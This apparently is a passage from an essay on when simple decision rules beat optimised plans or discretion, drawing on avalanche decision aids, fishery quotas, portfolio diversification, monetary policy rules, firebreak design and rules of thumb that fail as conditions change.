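People who know what a rule-follower will do can plan around it. If crews know in autumn at what stock level the bay will close, they can arrange other work. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, similarly argue that firms that know a regulatory requirement in advance don't waste money by doing too much, or pay for expensive changes later because they did too little.

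Haksöz and colleagues describe a rule of this kind at Li and Fung, a company that coordinates thousands of suppliers. The company gives each supplier enough work to fill 30% to 70% of its capacity. The lower limit makes the relationship worth some effort to both sides, and the upper limit leaves the supplier free to serve other customers. Li and Fung's managers set the limits from experience, without an optimisation model.

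Predictability helps only if other people want to cooperate. An attacker who learned the checkpoint rule could bring a passenger and slow down. Even when people want to cooperate, many of them following the same rule at once can create a new danger.

### Testing avalanche aids on past accidents

Researchers have tested avalanche decision aids on far more cases than they have most other rules for use under pressure. In 2003, avalanches killed 29 people in Western Canada, almost twice the usual number for a winter. Courses there had taught amateurs a simplified version of the professionals' method, but many amateurs lacked the experience to apply it. With the Obvious Clues Method, a skier instead counts how many of seven signs are present: recent avalanches, recent loading by snow, wind or rain, an obvious avalanche path, a terrain trap such as a gully, a high danger rating, unstable snow,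 and a recent thaw.

*Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States* (McCammon and Hägeli, 2004) compared the Obvious Clues Method, a simple count of clues, with four European aids on 33 years of accidents. It scored each aid on the accidents it would have prevented, the terrain it left open and how easy it was to use. The Obvious Clues Method scored best in the most cases. *An evaluation of rule-based decision tools for travel in avalanche terrain* (McCammon and Hägeli, 2007) applied five aids to 751 accidents and found that the aids would have prevented between 60% and 92% of them. Only the Obvious Clues Method did well when the official danger was low or moderate, and it again gave the best balance for most of the simulated users.

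The overall ranking can't show that simple aids predict avalanches better, because ease of use was part of the score. McCammon had also devised the winning method. Missing information is a more serious problem. According to *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context* (Uttl, McDouall and colleagues, 2012), McCammon and Hägeli tested each aid only on accidents whose reports had all the information it needed, which left a different and much smaller set for each aid. Uttl and colleagues redid the count with more than 1,000 American and Canadian accidents. For the Obvious Clues Method and the NivoTest, they treated any sign a report didn't mention as absent. For Munter's aid, they filled each gap with a value drawn at random from other reports.

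| Aid | Accidents used in the first count, out of 751 | Share prevented in the recount |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious Clues (stop at five or more) | 252 | 14% |
| NivoTest | 115 | 17% |
| Munter's beginner method | 280 | 75% |

Haegeli and colleagues had given a figure of 47% for the same limit of five clues. The 14% is a minimum for the accidents in the recount, since any clue missing from a report could only raise it. Even so, the two figures are too far apart to tell how much the method would help.

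Uttl and colleagues also describe a mock aid they had tested earlier, in which the skier tosses seven coins and stays off the slope if more than four land heads. In their test it prevented as many accidents as the Obvious Clues Method. The chance of more than four heads is 29 in 128, or about 23%, so the coins would "prevent" about 23% of any set of accidents, but they would also rule out about 23% of safe trips. An aid is useful only if it rules out a larger share of trips that end in accidents than of trips that end safely, which is Heiner's condition for acting on a signal.

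None of the counts of past accidents measures the share of safe trips that an aid would have forbidden. McCammon and Hägeli used slope angles to compare how much terrain the aids left open, and found that the NivoTest and the Obvious Clues Method gave skiers more freedom in woods beside dangerous slopes. They did not count forbidden safe trips, and Haegeli and colleagues note that good data on how often people go out are hard to collect. Munter's method did best in the recount, but Uttl and colleagues say that in Canada it would keep skiers off all avalanche terrain for most of the winter. *An Evaluation of Rule-Based Decision Support Methods in Norway 2005-2014* found that two simple aids could have prevented 93% and 100% of 30 fatal accidents, but these figures don't show whether the aids would have forbidden too many safe trips, since a rule of never skiing would also have prevented 100%.

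People can find a decision aid hard to follow even when it is easy to understand. *Avalanche decision-making frameworks* (Landrø, Hetland and colleagues) cites a study in the Alps that found little use of avalanche decision aids among the amateurs they were meant for, and a later one that found no formal use in the groups it interviewed. One likely reason is that the aids rule out so much terrain. Some short advice seems to help, since McCammon and McNeil (2024) found that every behaviour recommended in eight American safety messages reduced deaths, but they did not compare following that advice with using a more complicated procedure.

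### How much structure a firm needs

Firms usually follow rules for some decisions and improvise others. Brisa, a Turkish tyre maker in the review by Haksöz and colleagues, buys its critical materials from two suppliers, one nearby and one far away. When the 2011 tsunami hit Japan, this rule let Brisa move one order to an American supplier, and its staff improvised the rest by changing some production recipes and using a substitute material. Its supply chain director called the impact minimal, but the review includes no comparison with similar firms that lacked the rule.

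In a 2009 computer simulation by Jason Davis, Kathleen Eisenhardt and Christopher Bingham, firms faced a stream of business opportunities and handled each partly by following rules and partly by improvising. Rules saved attention but fitted fewer opportunities. Firms performed best with a moderate amount of structure, and too little hurt performance more than too much. As the market became less predictable, the best amount of structure fell and the range of amounts that worked well narrowed.

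This is a reason not to add more rules whenever the world becomes harder to predict. A manager in an unpredictable market also has less room for error in choosing how many rules to have. Davis and his co-authors built the trade-off between efficiency and flexibility into their model, so it is less surprising that a moderate number of rules works best than that performance falls unevenly on either side of that number. They scored firms on the opportunities they captured, not on how well they avoided ruin.

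### What a fixed rule cannot use

Lawyers and economists distinguish a rule, which sets out in advance what people must do, from a standard such as "take due care", whose exact meaning an official or a court decides after people have acted. Kotowski and colleagues show what a regulator can learn by waiting.

Suppose a new kind of net would save young fish worth £10,000 per boat. Fitting it costs some boats £4,000 and others £14,000, and only the owners know which. The authority must treat all boats alike, and thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of them have the low cost. Requiring the net gains an average of £4,000 per boat if 80% have the low cost and loses £2,000 if 20% do, so the rule is worth £1,000 per boat on average. The authority could instead set a standard of "reasonable care", watch how many owners fit the net, and then require it only if 80% have the low cost. This gains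 £2,000 per boat on average, so the standard is better as long as the owners' wrong guesses cost less than £1,000 per boat.

Kotowski and colleagues conclude that standards become more attractive when the regulator is more uncertain about costs and when people can cheaply correct a wrong guess. The case for standards is weaker when there are large players, because they can influence the regulator's later decision, which they couldn't do with a rule set in advance. For example, if one company owned every boat, it could leave the nets off, knowing the authority would not want to force an expensive refit.

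People can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. If the authority limits the length of boats to limit the catch, owners can build wider boats with bigger engines. Kotowski and colleagues leave such avoidance out of their model. A standard against overfishing would cover the wider boats, but every crew could dispute whether it had overfished.

Rules can be wrong even when everybody obeys them in good faith. In *A Theory of Rule Development* (Ellison and Holden, 2013), an employer knows the best action in every situation but can describe it only by comparison with past situations, and the employee must act before there is time to ask. For example, a boat owner might tell a new skipper to stay in port whenever the wind is within a certain number of knots of last Tuesday's 30. If staying in is right at 25 knots and above, a margin of five knots never keeps the boat in wrongly. But the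 owner may prefer a margin of eight. That rule wrongly keeps the boat in at 22 knots, but it also keeps it in at 38, when going out could sink it. Ellison and Holden show that the best available rules are usually too broad in this way. If the owner can't change a rule later, she may start with a narrow one to leave room for better rules.

When no rule applies, their employee doesn't know what to do and picks an action at random. This makes broad rules look better than they would with an experienced skipper, who wouldn't need a rule to stay in port in 38-knot winds.

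### When discretion should win

The case for discretion is strongest when the person on the spot has relevant skill and can see something that the people who wrote the rule could not. On Flight 1549, Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it, which kept the plane's electrical systems running. Haegeli and colleagues likewise recommend rules for novices and a gradual move to fuller knowledge as people gain experience. Landrø and colleagues surveyed 100 avalanche experts, who averaged 28 years of ski touring. The experts knew the published aids but seldom used them, and only 18 used the combination of danger rating and slope angle that is central to many of the aids.

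Experience is a good reason to trust someone only if it has corrected their mistakes. A skier who crosses a dangerous slope safely may wrongly conclude that it was safe, and 28 years of such experiences can produce confidence without skill. The survey shows how experts decide, but not whether they have fewer accidents than they would with a decision aid.

Discretion also makes more sense when mistakes are reversible and the person deciding has little to gain from a convenient answer. In the bay, skippers could choose where to fish and when to turn back, since they know the water and a poor choice usually costs a day's income. They should not decide whether the stock is healthy enough to ignore a closure, because they profit from fishing and the stock may not recover. If a closure might sometimes be a mistake, the authority can let somebody with no stake in the catch lift it. Waiting a day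 for that person's decision does little harm, because the fish stay in the sea in the meantime.

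## What simple rules give up against optimised plans

A simple rule usually earns less than an optimised plan when the plan's model is right. How wrong the model must be before the rule does better depends on the decision. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) examines a closely related choice between an ordinary optimal plan and plans designed to withstand errors in the estimates. In the simulations, the ordinary plan did better until the estimates were wrong by a substantial margin in the most harmful direction.

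### When to replace a bus engine

The problem comes from a 1987 study by the economist John Rust. Each month, the manager of a bus fleet decides whether to give a bus basic maintenance or a new engine. Maintenance costs more as the engine's mileage rises, while a new engine has a fixed price and resets the mileage to zero. The best time to replace the engine depends on how far the bus will travel, which the manager can only estimate from past records.

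Blesch and Eisenhauer call a policy "as-if" when the manager treats the estimated probabilities as true. Under a robust policy, he considers every set of probabilities that he cannot reject at a confidence level $\omega$, and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. The two policies are the same when $\omega$ is 0. In Rust's records, buses travelled 10,000 miles or more in about 1.2% of months. In the worst case, this rises to 1.7% when $\omega$ is 0.5 and to 2.5% when it is 0.95.

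Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months. When the true probabilities were the worst case for $\omega=0.95$, the as-if policy did about 14% worse than the manager would have expected. But it beat both robust policies when the errors in the estimated probabilities were smaller. The robust policy built for $\omega=0.5$ did better than the as-if policy only when the true probabilities were worse than the worst case for an $\omega$ of about 0.2. The one built for $\omega=0.95$ did better only when they were worse than the worst case for an $\omega$ of about 0.5.

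With a sample of this size, chance alone often produces errors as large as those at the crossover points. It puts the truth outside the range for $\omega=0.2$ about 80% of the time, and outside the range for 0.5 about half the time. But the simulations assume that the error points in the most harmful direction, which seldom happens by chance. Blesch and Eisenhauer also raised the costs above Rust's estimates, because errors about mileage had little effect on the decisions at the original values, so the manager of Rust's actual fleet would have had less to gain from robustness.

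A robust policy also may not look cautious. At 75,000 miles, the as-if manager keeps the old engine for another month 25% of the time, while the manager who prepares for the worst case at $\omega=0.95$ keeps it 43% of the time. The worst case is heavy use, but each month's maintenance cost depends on the mileage at the start of the month, so heavy use during the month doesn't raise that month's cost.

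Blesch and Eisenhauer then asked how robust a policy the manager should choose before seeing any records. They simulated 100 samples for each of many possible true probabilities. The best choice was $\omega=0.36$ under maximin, 0.1 under minimax regret, and 0, the as-if policy, when every possibility had equal weight. So even a manager who cares only about the worst result should stop well short of the most robust policy.

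Their simpler example shows why the criteria give different answers. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and guesses what share of the urn's balls are black. Her penalty is the square of her error. She could guess the share in her sample, or move that guess 10% of the way towards one half. The second guess has the smaller expected penalty only if the true share is between about 24% and 76%. Its worst expected penalty is also smaller, so it is the better choice under maximin. But if all shares are equally likely, guessing the sample share does better on average.

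### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the return people give up when the model is right so that they lose less when it is wrong. Let $C$ be this price and $L$ the loss they avoid when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability $q$, the protection costs $(1-q)C$ on average and saves $qL$, so it is worth having when

$$q>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a model estimates that the best yearly catch in the bay is 100 tonnes, and missing the best catch by $d$ tonnes costs £50 × $d^2$. The optimised plan is to catch 100 tonnes, while a more careful rule limits the catch to 80. If the model is right, following the rule costs £50 × $20^2$, or £20,000 a year. If the best catch is really 80 tonnes, following the rule saves the same amount. With only these two possibilities, the model must be wrong more than half the time for the rule to be better on average.

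If the best catch is actually 90 tonnes, the plan and the rule do equally well. In general, when losses grow with the square of the error, a margin of $m$ reduces losses once the error in the harmful direction exceeds $m/2$. The bus simulations roughly fit this pattern. With three mileage categories, the distance from the estimate to the edge of the range grows approximately with $\sqrt{-\ln(1-\omega)}$. On this scale, the robust policies began to outperform the as-if policy at about 57% and 48% of the distances they were designed for.

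A safety margin against one kind of error also makes the opposite error more expensive. If the best catch is really 110 tonnes, the optimised plan loses £5,000 and the simple rule loses £45,000.

The rule is easier to justify when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose that exceeding the best catch by more than 20 tonnes destroys the stock, at a cost of £2 million. If the best catch is really 75 tonnes, the plan causes a collapse, while the rule loses only £1,250. The rule still costs £20,000, but it now avoids a loss of almost £2 million, so it is worth following if the chance of such an error is above about 1%. An authority that can't estimate this chance exactly may still be able to judge whether it is above 1%.

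### One model, many models or a tuned rule

People who compare simple rules with optimisation often conflate three kinds of optimisation. A single-model plan, such as the as-if bus policy, is the best course of action according to one set of estimates. A many-model plan, such as one of the robust bus policies, is the best according to some score over several sets of estimates. A tuned rule is a simple rule with a few optimised settings, such as the stock level at which a fishery closes.

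Suppose the authority has two models of the bay, A and B, and thinks they are equally likely. The table gives invented incomes in millions of pounds.

| | A is right | B is right | Average of A and B | A disease that neither model includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model plan for A | 100 | 40 | 70 | −50 |
| Many-model plan | 90 | 80 | 85 | −20 |
| Tuned rule | 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 40 |

The tuned rule beats the single-model plan for A on average but loses to the many-model plan. Anyone who tested it only against the plan for A might wrongly conclude that simple rules do better than optimised plans. Compared with the many-model plan, the tuned rule gives up 7.5 if the disease doesn't occur and avoids a loss of 60 if it does, so the rule is better when the disease has a probability above about 11%.

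A planner who can choose any policy, including the tuned rule, can always find a many-model plan that scores at least as well as the rule on the listed models. The rule can still do better in practice if the true environment is not on the list, the planner weights the models wrongly, the best plan is too hard to compute, or people make mistakes in carrying it out. Blesch and Eisenhauer didn't test a simple rule, such as replacing every engine at 70,000 miles, so their results help a manager decide how many possibilities to optimise over, but not whether to use a simple rule instead.

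### Splitting savings equally

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, tested an equal split among N assets against 14 models of optimal investment, using seven sets of monthly returns. For each month, they estimated the models from the previous 120 months and recorded what each portfolio earned that month. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation.

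On a set of American stock-market sectors, an investor who knew the whole period's averages and correlations in advance would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. The equal split achieved 0.19, and Markowitz's method, using only the past ten years of data, achieved 0.08. On a set of international share indexes, the figures were 0.21, 0.13 and −0.07. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split. The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), reported the same result. The gap between 0.38 and 0.19 probably overstates what an investor gives up by splitting equally, because a portfolio chosen with hindsight also benefits from chance movements in the period.

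Markowitz's method can turn a small error into a huge bet. In one of their examples, two assets both return 8% on average and are equally volatile, with a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method gives the two assets weights in proportion to

$$0.09-0.99\times0.08=0.0108\quad\text{and}\quad0.08-0.99\times0.09=-0.0091$$

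Dividing each by their sum, 0.0017, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The investor would therefore borrow and sell an amount of the second asset worth more than five times her wealth to buy more of the first. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites research showing that errors in average returns do roughly ten times as much damage as comparable errors in variances. It also points out that even an equal split that is far from the true best portfolio can beat the estimated best one.

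DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50 assets. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived a formula that helps explain these figures. If the best possible Sharpe ratio is $SR$, and the equal split achieves a fraction $\delta$ of it, the estimated plan does better with $T$ months of data, when $N$ and $T$ are both large, if

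$$\frac{N}{T}<\frac{1-\delta^2}{1+\delta^2/SR^2}$$

Yuan and Zhou use a monthly $SR$ of 0.144, close to that of large American companies, and assume that the equal split achieves 85% of it. The right-hand side is then about 0.78%, so 25 assets require about 3,200 months. But if the equal split achieves only half the best ratio, about 430 months (36 years) are enough. The claim that investors need centuries of data therefore depends on the equal split being nearly as good as the best plan.

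Yuan and Zhou prove that an equal split among enough assets is optimal when a single common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out. They find that combining the equal split with an estimated portfolio did better when there were few assets relative to the length of the record. With many assets, adding portfolios chosen by machine learning helped, but they warn that this advantage may not last.

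Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in 2010, and again in *In Defense of Optimization* (2025), that earlier tests made optimisation look bad by using the average return of the past five years as a forecast. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, gives their example of February 2009, when returns over the previous five years had averaged −5.66% a year for shares in large American companies and about 3% a year for bonds. No sensible investor would have expected shares to keep doing worse than bonds. Kritzman and colleagues report that optimisation beat the equal split when they used simple, plausible expectations instead.

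This is a good objection to the tests, but anyone who makes it must also accept that investors should ignore some of the recent data. Kritzman and colleagues go too far in saying that an equal split implies all information about returns and risks is worthless. An investor may split her money equally because she thinks the information is real but too inaccurate to act on. Their article also appears on the website of State Street, an investment firm with an interest in the value of optimisation.

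*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023. The table shows each strategy's certainty equivalent (the safe return an investor would accept instead of the strategy) in percent per month, after trading costs. The last column shows results when short selling (selling borrowed holdings) is banned.

| Assets | Equal split | Markowitz | Markowitz without short selling |
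|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| American industries | 0.84 | −141.83 | 0.66 |
| International indexes | 0.33 | −1.24 | 0.57 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 0.30 | −65.66 | 0.53 |
| 21 portfolios, mostly sorted by size and value | 0.87 | 2.75 | 1.03 |
| The same with three more | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Markowitz's method without restrictions earned much more than the equal split in one case and did disastrously in two others. Banning short selling prevented both disasters, and the restricted method beat the equal split in five of the six cases, though the evidence for each difference was fairly weak (P-values from 0.04 to 0.09). The strongest support for optimisation in these data thus comes from combining an optimised plan with a simple limit. No strategy beat the equal split in every case on every measure, but more strategies beat it in some cases than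 did so in the original study.

The data sets researchers choose may also favour optimised strategies. Li warns in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that results from a few data sets can suffer from selection bias, and compares an equal split with 13 optimised strategies across many data sets. Collins cites Valeriy Zakamulin's suggestion that optimised strategies do well on the data sets researchers usually choose because less volatile shares tend to do better in that data. He also cites Hsu and colleagues, who argue that most of the advantage of optimised strategies disappears after a correction for selective testing and reporting.

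Most of these tests compare single-model plans with a rule with no settings to tune. But an investor still has to decide what to count as an asset. If she can buy two bond funds and three share funds, she puts 60% of her money in shares by splitting it equally among the funds, but 50% by splitting it equally between bonds and shares. The tests also measure ordinary performance better than protection from ruin. Collins notes that a strategy can have an excellent Sharpe ratio until the disaster it was exposed to happens.

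### Setting interest rates

Central banks also must act without knowing which model of the economy is right. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared interest-rate rules in four models, including one that Federal Reserve staff used. For each model and type of rule, they calculated a frontier, which shows the least that inflation can vary for any given variation in output. They excluded rules that made interest rates vary too much.

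The simple rules that did well set the change in the interest rate instead of its level. Such a rule can take the form

$$i_t=i_{t-1}+a(\pi_t-\pi^*)+b\,y_t$$

where $i_t$ is the interest rate, $\pi_t-\pi^*$ is how far inflation is above its target, and $y_t$ is how far output is above its sustainable level, in percent. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, inflation is two points too high and output is 1% too low, the bank raises the interest rate by half a point. The bank doesn't need to know what level of interest rates would keep the economy in balance.

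When Levin and colleagues tuned a rule of this type in one model and tested it in the other three, it came very close to the frontier in each. Rules with more variables or more past values could fit one model better, but they usually did badly in the others. This resembles overfitting, except that the rules fitted the features of one model rather than chance patterns in past data.

The comparison is between tuned rules with few settings and tuned rules with more. It is good evidence that a bank should limit the number of settings if it tunes its rule in one model. It is weaker evidence against tuning a complicated rule in all four models at once, because that rule might use the extra variables only where they helped in several models.

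All four models also assume that people form rational expectations, meaning that they make the best use of what they know about the economy and the bank's policy. A rule that changes rates gradually can then work partly because people expect further changes. If people instead assume that inflation will stay as it was last year, the same gradual changes might come too late. The four models can't show how well the rule would work without rational expectations.

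Levin and colleagues also judged the rules by how much inflation and output varied, not by how often they led to a financial crisis. A rule that keeps inflation steady may do nothing to stop banks from taking too much risk. Simple rules gave up little compared with optimised plans in these models, but we can't tell from this how much catastrophic loss a simple rule would avoid.

### Setting catch quotas

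In a full stock assessment, scientists use catches, surveys and the ages of fish to estimate how many fish of each age there are. A simpler rule adjusts the quota directly from surveys of the whole stock. For example, it might cut the quota by 5% whenever the last three surveys average 10% below a target.

*Complex assessments or simple management procedures for efficient fisheries management* (Geromont and Butterworth, 2015) compares 20 years of actual management of four North Atlantic stocks under full assessments with what simple rules based on surveys could have achieved. The simple rules gave almost the same catches and risks, and quotas changed much less from year to year, which helps crews plan. If this is right, simple rules would have given up almost nothing for these stocks. *Effective fisheries management with few data* (Geromont, 2014) argues that simple rules could save money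 even for valuable stocks with plenty of data.

The survey rules are easy to follow but may take a lot of work to design. According to *Generic management procedures for data poor fisheries*, a management procedure is a harvest rule that scientists have tested in simulations to see how well it copes with uncertainty about the stock. If they choose the rule's settings by testing them on many simulated stocks, they are optimising over many models, but only among simple rules. Geromont and Butterworth therefore compared tuned rules with what people actually did using assessments, not with the best possible many-model plan.

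Their results also depend on a model of how each stock would have responded to different catches, and an error in that model could make a rule look safer than it was. Actual quotas may reflect bargaining between governments as well as scientific advice, so quotas that made better use of the same assessments might have done better. Four stocks over 20 years give only 80 stock-years. Even if each stock had a 1% chance of collapsing every year, there would be a 45% chance of seeing no collapse in that record.

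Most simple procedures come from places with good data. *Performance review of simple management procedures* notes that people there usually had enough information for a conventional assessment. A rule tuned on decades of good surveys may not work as well in a bay with five years of poor ones. Full models may also become more useful as the sea warms, because they can include the effects of temperature.

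However, better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. The ecologist Carl Boettiger calls one version of this problem the forecast trap. Suppose two models give the yearly growth of a stock of $S$ thousand tonnes as

$$0.8\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{100}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad0.48\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{300}\right)$$

At $S=50$, both models correctly predict growth of 20. According to the first model, this is the largest catch the stock can sustain, so an authority that uses that model takes 20 every year and keeps the stock at 50. The model's forecasts are always right. But if the second model is true, the authority could let the stock grow to 150 and then take 36 every year. It never finds this out, because its policy keeps the stock at a level where the two models agree.

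A simple rule with a target of 50 would have the same problem. To find out which model is right, the authority would have to reduce fishing for a few years and see how the stock grows. This costs some income now, but a closure is usually easier to reverse than a collapse.

### Placing firebreaks

An optimised plan can also create conditions for a catastrophe. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a forest whose landowner wants as many trees as possible but knows sparks will sometimes fall. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, so she leaves gaps as firebreaks. With a good layout, she can plant densely and lose very little on average.

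The best layout of firebreaks protects the places where sparks are likely to fall, but leaves large unbroken areas where sparks are rare. The sizes of the fires then follow a power law, with many small fires and a few enormous ones, even when the distribution of sparks does not. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* calls such systems "robust, yet fragile", because they cope well with the dangers they were designed for but can be very vulnerable to others.

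A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a forest has a dry half, where one spark falls every year, and a wet half of the same size, where one falls every 1,000 years. The owner divides each half into square patches separated by firebreaks. A spark burns one whole patch, so if a patch has area $a$ and sparks fall at rate $p$, the average loss is $pa$. The length of firebreak per hectare is proportional to $1/\sqrt a$. With a fixed total length of firebreak, the owner minimises the average loss when

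$$a\propto p^{-2/3}$$

The patches in the wet half should therefore be $1{,}000^{2/3}=100$ times as large as those in the dry half. The table compares this layout with two others that use the same length of firebreak. The last column shows what happens if the climate changes and the wet half also gets one spark a year.

| Layout | Dry patches (ha) | Wet patches (ha) | Yearly loss if the model is right (ha) | Yearly loss after the change (ha) |
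|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 1 | 100 | 1.10 | 101 |
| No patch above 25 ha | 1.23 | 25 | 1.26 | 26.2 |
| Equal patches | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 6.6 |

Equal patches triple the usual loss, but reduce the loss after the change from 101 hectares a year to less than seven. By the break-even formula, they are better than the optimised layout if the change is more than about 2.3% likely. The 25-hectare limit raises the usual loss much less, by 0.16 hectares a year, and makes the largest possible fire a quarter as large, so it is worth having if the change is more than about 0.2% likely.

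Newman, Girvan and Farmer, in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found the same kind of protection in a more general model. They made the landowner averse to risk, so that large fires counted more than in proportion to their area. This cut off the far end of the power law, and the best layout had far fewer disastrous fires. In exchange, the landowner accepts a higher average loss. In the simplified forest above, the increase is small, but it would be larger if sparks almost never fell in the wet half and the owner had very few firebreaks.

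Both studies compare plans optimised for different goals, and neither tests a simple rule. They show that optimising for the right goal can reduce the risk of catastrophe. But Newman and colleagues' risk-averse owner still relies on knowing where sparks usually fall. If she is wrong, smaller patches help, but most of her firebreaks may still be in the wrong place.

Foresters can try to reduce this problem by planning for many possible fires. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) simulates forests over 30 years under two climate scenarios, with outcomes that range from no fires to very severe ones. It selects a mixture of management methods that minimises the largest relative regret for lost timber, other benefits and fire damage. The landowner doesn't have to say how likely each fire is, but she still needs to know how bad the worst ones could be. Because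 the simulated fires don't recur within the 30 years, the researchers had to use a general statistical relationship between averages and variation to estimate how much fire losses vary. If this relationship fails for the largest fires, the range of outcomes may be too narrow for the fires the landowner most needs protection from.

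## When following a simple rule leads to catastrophe

A simple rule's good record can be weak evidence that the rule is safe. A plan for firebreaks, for example, can look excellent for decades simply because no spark has fallen in the wet half of the forest. The danger may be rare, or the conditions that made the rule work may be disappearing. In other cases one mistake sets off many more, or the rule works only while few people follow it.

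### A guard who is right 99.9% of the time

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2022) describes a security guard who decides that every noise he hears is only the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be just as accurate.

Accuracy gives a missed robbery and a false alarm equal weight, but each mistake should be weighted by its cost, as in Heiner's condition for acting on a signal. Suppose one noise in 1,000 is a robbery, a missed robbery costs £50,000 and a false alarm costs £100. The table shows the average cost of each kind of mistake.

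| Guard | Right | Missed robberies, per noise | False alarms, per noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every noise | 99.9% | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| Catches 90% of robberies, with false alarms for 5% of other noises | 95% | £5 | £5 | £10 |

The second guard makes 50 times as many mistakes as the guard who ignores everything, but costs a fifth as much. If a false alarm costs more than about £900, however, the guard who ignores everything is cheaper.

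*Rock is Strong*, by the blogger thezvi, makes this objection to several of Alexander's examples. In one, a weatherman in a port always says that no hurricane is coming, until a hurricane sinks the ships. His rivals' warnings kept ships in harbour, and nobody had shown that those warnings were better than guesses. In another, a doctor tells every patient to take two aspirin. By thezvi's calculation, she sees 160,000 patients in her career and misses three fatal cancers, one of them untreatable, so she spares 80,000 people needless tests for each death she could have prevented. That is a fair defence if the alternative is to test everyone, but not if she could have tested only the patients with alarming symptoms.

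Whether 99.9% accuracy is good enough also depends on how often people use the rule. A former lifeguard who commented on thezvi's essay estimated that somebody was drowning in about one of every 100,000 checks of the pool. At one check every 20 seconds, an eight-hour day has 1,440 checks. A lifeguard who never looked at the water and assumed nobody was drowning would be right 99.999% of the time and would miss a drowning swimmer about every 70 working days.

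Judging people by their records can make matters worse. Alexander imagines a volcano with a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen who punishes advisers for false alarms. An adviser who always says the volcano is safe has a 96% chance of finishing a 40-year career without a mistake. One who studies the lava and wrongly raises the alarm in 2% of years has at most a 45% chance. If the queen promotes advisers with clean records, she will eventually have nobody who studies the lava. She may also start out 99.9% sure that the volcano is safe and become 99.999% sure when all her experts agree, which makes the danger seem a hundred times smaller. But if they are all repeating the same rule, she has learned nothing from their agreement and should stay at 99.9%.

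### Rules that outlast their conditions

A rule that worked well for good reasons can also become dangerous later. Kaaronen's *Rules of thumb, from Holocene to Anthropocene* collects traditional rules that use one natural event to predict another. Indigenous peoples in British Columbia have used the growth of stinging nettles to time the seaweed harvest, but since the late 1990s the Gitga'at people's harvest has been out of step with the weather. Farmers on Java watch for buds on a wild yam as a sign of the rainy season, but they now question whether their calendar of such signs still works.

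People can use these rules without knowing why the two events go together, which makes the rules easy to teach but makes it hard to see when they will fail. If warmth brings on both the nettles and the seaweed, both come early in an early spring and the rule still works. If the seaweed depends on the length of the day instead, only the nettles come early, and the rule fails.

Migration has a similar effect, because people bring old rules to new places. In 1981, Laotian refugees in California ate poisonous mushrooms after using a test from home, in which poisonous mushrooms are supposed to turn boiled rice water red. In Germany in 2015, refugees picked white mushrooms that looked like ones from their own countries, and some ate the deadly *Amanita virosa*. Many Finnish foragers avoid all white mushrooms because of this species.

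Kaaronen suggests that a rule such as "only pick mushrooms you can identify with certainty" should work better when the environment changes. It isn't tied to any particular species, but people have to know when they are uncertain, and a refugee who mistakes a local mushroom for one from home may feel sure. The Finnish rule doesn't require people to judge their own certainty, though it offers no protection against a deadly brown mushroom.

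When a rule has a long record of success, people can take longer to notice that it has stopped working. Suppose a rule failed twice in 100 years and now fails in one year out of five. After five more years it will typically have failed once more, for a total of three failures in 105 years, so it still looks 97% reliable. Advice from elders has the same weakness. Their survival is good evidence that the mushrooms they ate were safe, but not that the mushrooms now growing in the same wood are safe.

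People do revise old rules. Builders in China used a fixed ratio of height to span for their roofs, but over the centuries they raised the ratio in cold periods, when heavy snow could bring down a gently sloping roof, and lowered it in warm ones. Rules for roofs are easier to revise than most because every other builder can learn from one collapse. A fishing authority with only one stock may not get a clear warning until the fish are gone. Kaaronen acknowledges that there are few case studies and that much of the argument is about what is likely to happen, so the examples don't show how often traditional rules fail.

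### One mistaken retaliation

Two crews might agree to stay out of each other's half of the bay and enforce the agreement by tit-for-tat. Each stays out the first season, and then does whatever the other did last season. Kaaronen mentions a related rule from the trenches of the First World War, where small units didn't attack as long as the enemy didn't.

Suppose each crew earns 3 in a season when both stay out and 1 when both raid. If only one raids, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One season, crew A strays over the line in fog. The next season, B raids in return, while A copies B's earlier restraint and stays out. Then A retaliates and B stays out. They keep taking turns raiding, so each averages 2.5 a season instead of 3. Another mistake may restore peace or start both crews raiding in the same season.

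If both crews make such mistakes in the same small share of seasons, they eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of raiding and staying out. Each then earns an average of $(3+0+5+1)/4=2.25$. The average is the same whether each crew errs in one season out of 100 or one out of 10,000, because a lower error rate only delays the drop to that level. With a 1% error rate, there is an 82% chance that the first ten seasons pass without any mistake, which would make the agreement look very reliable.

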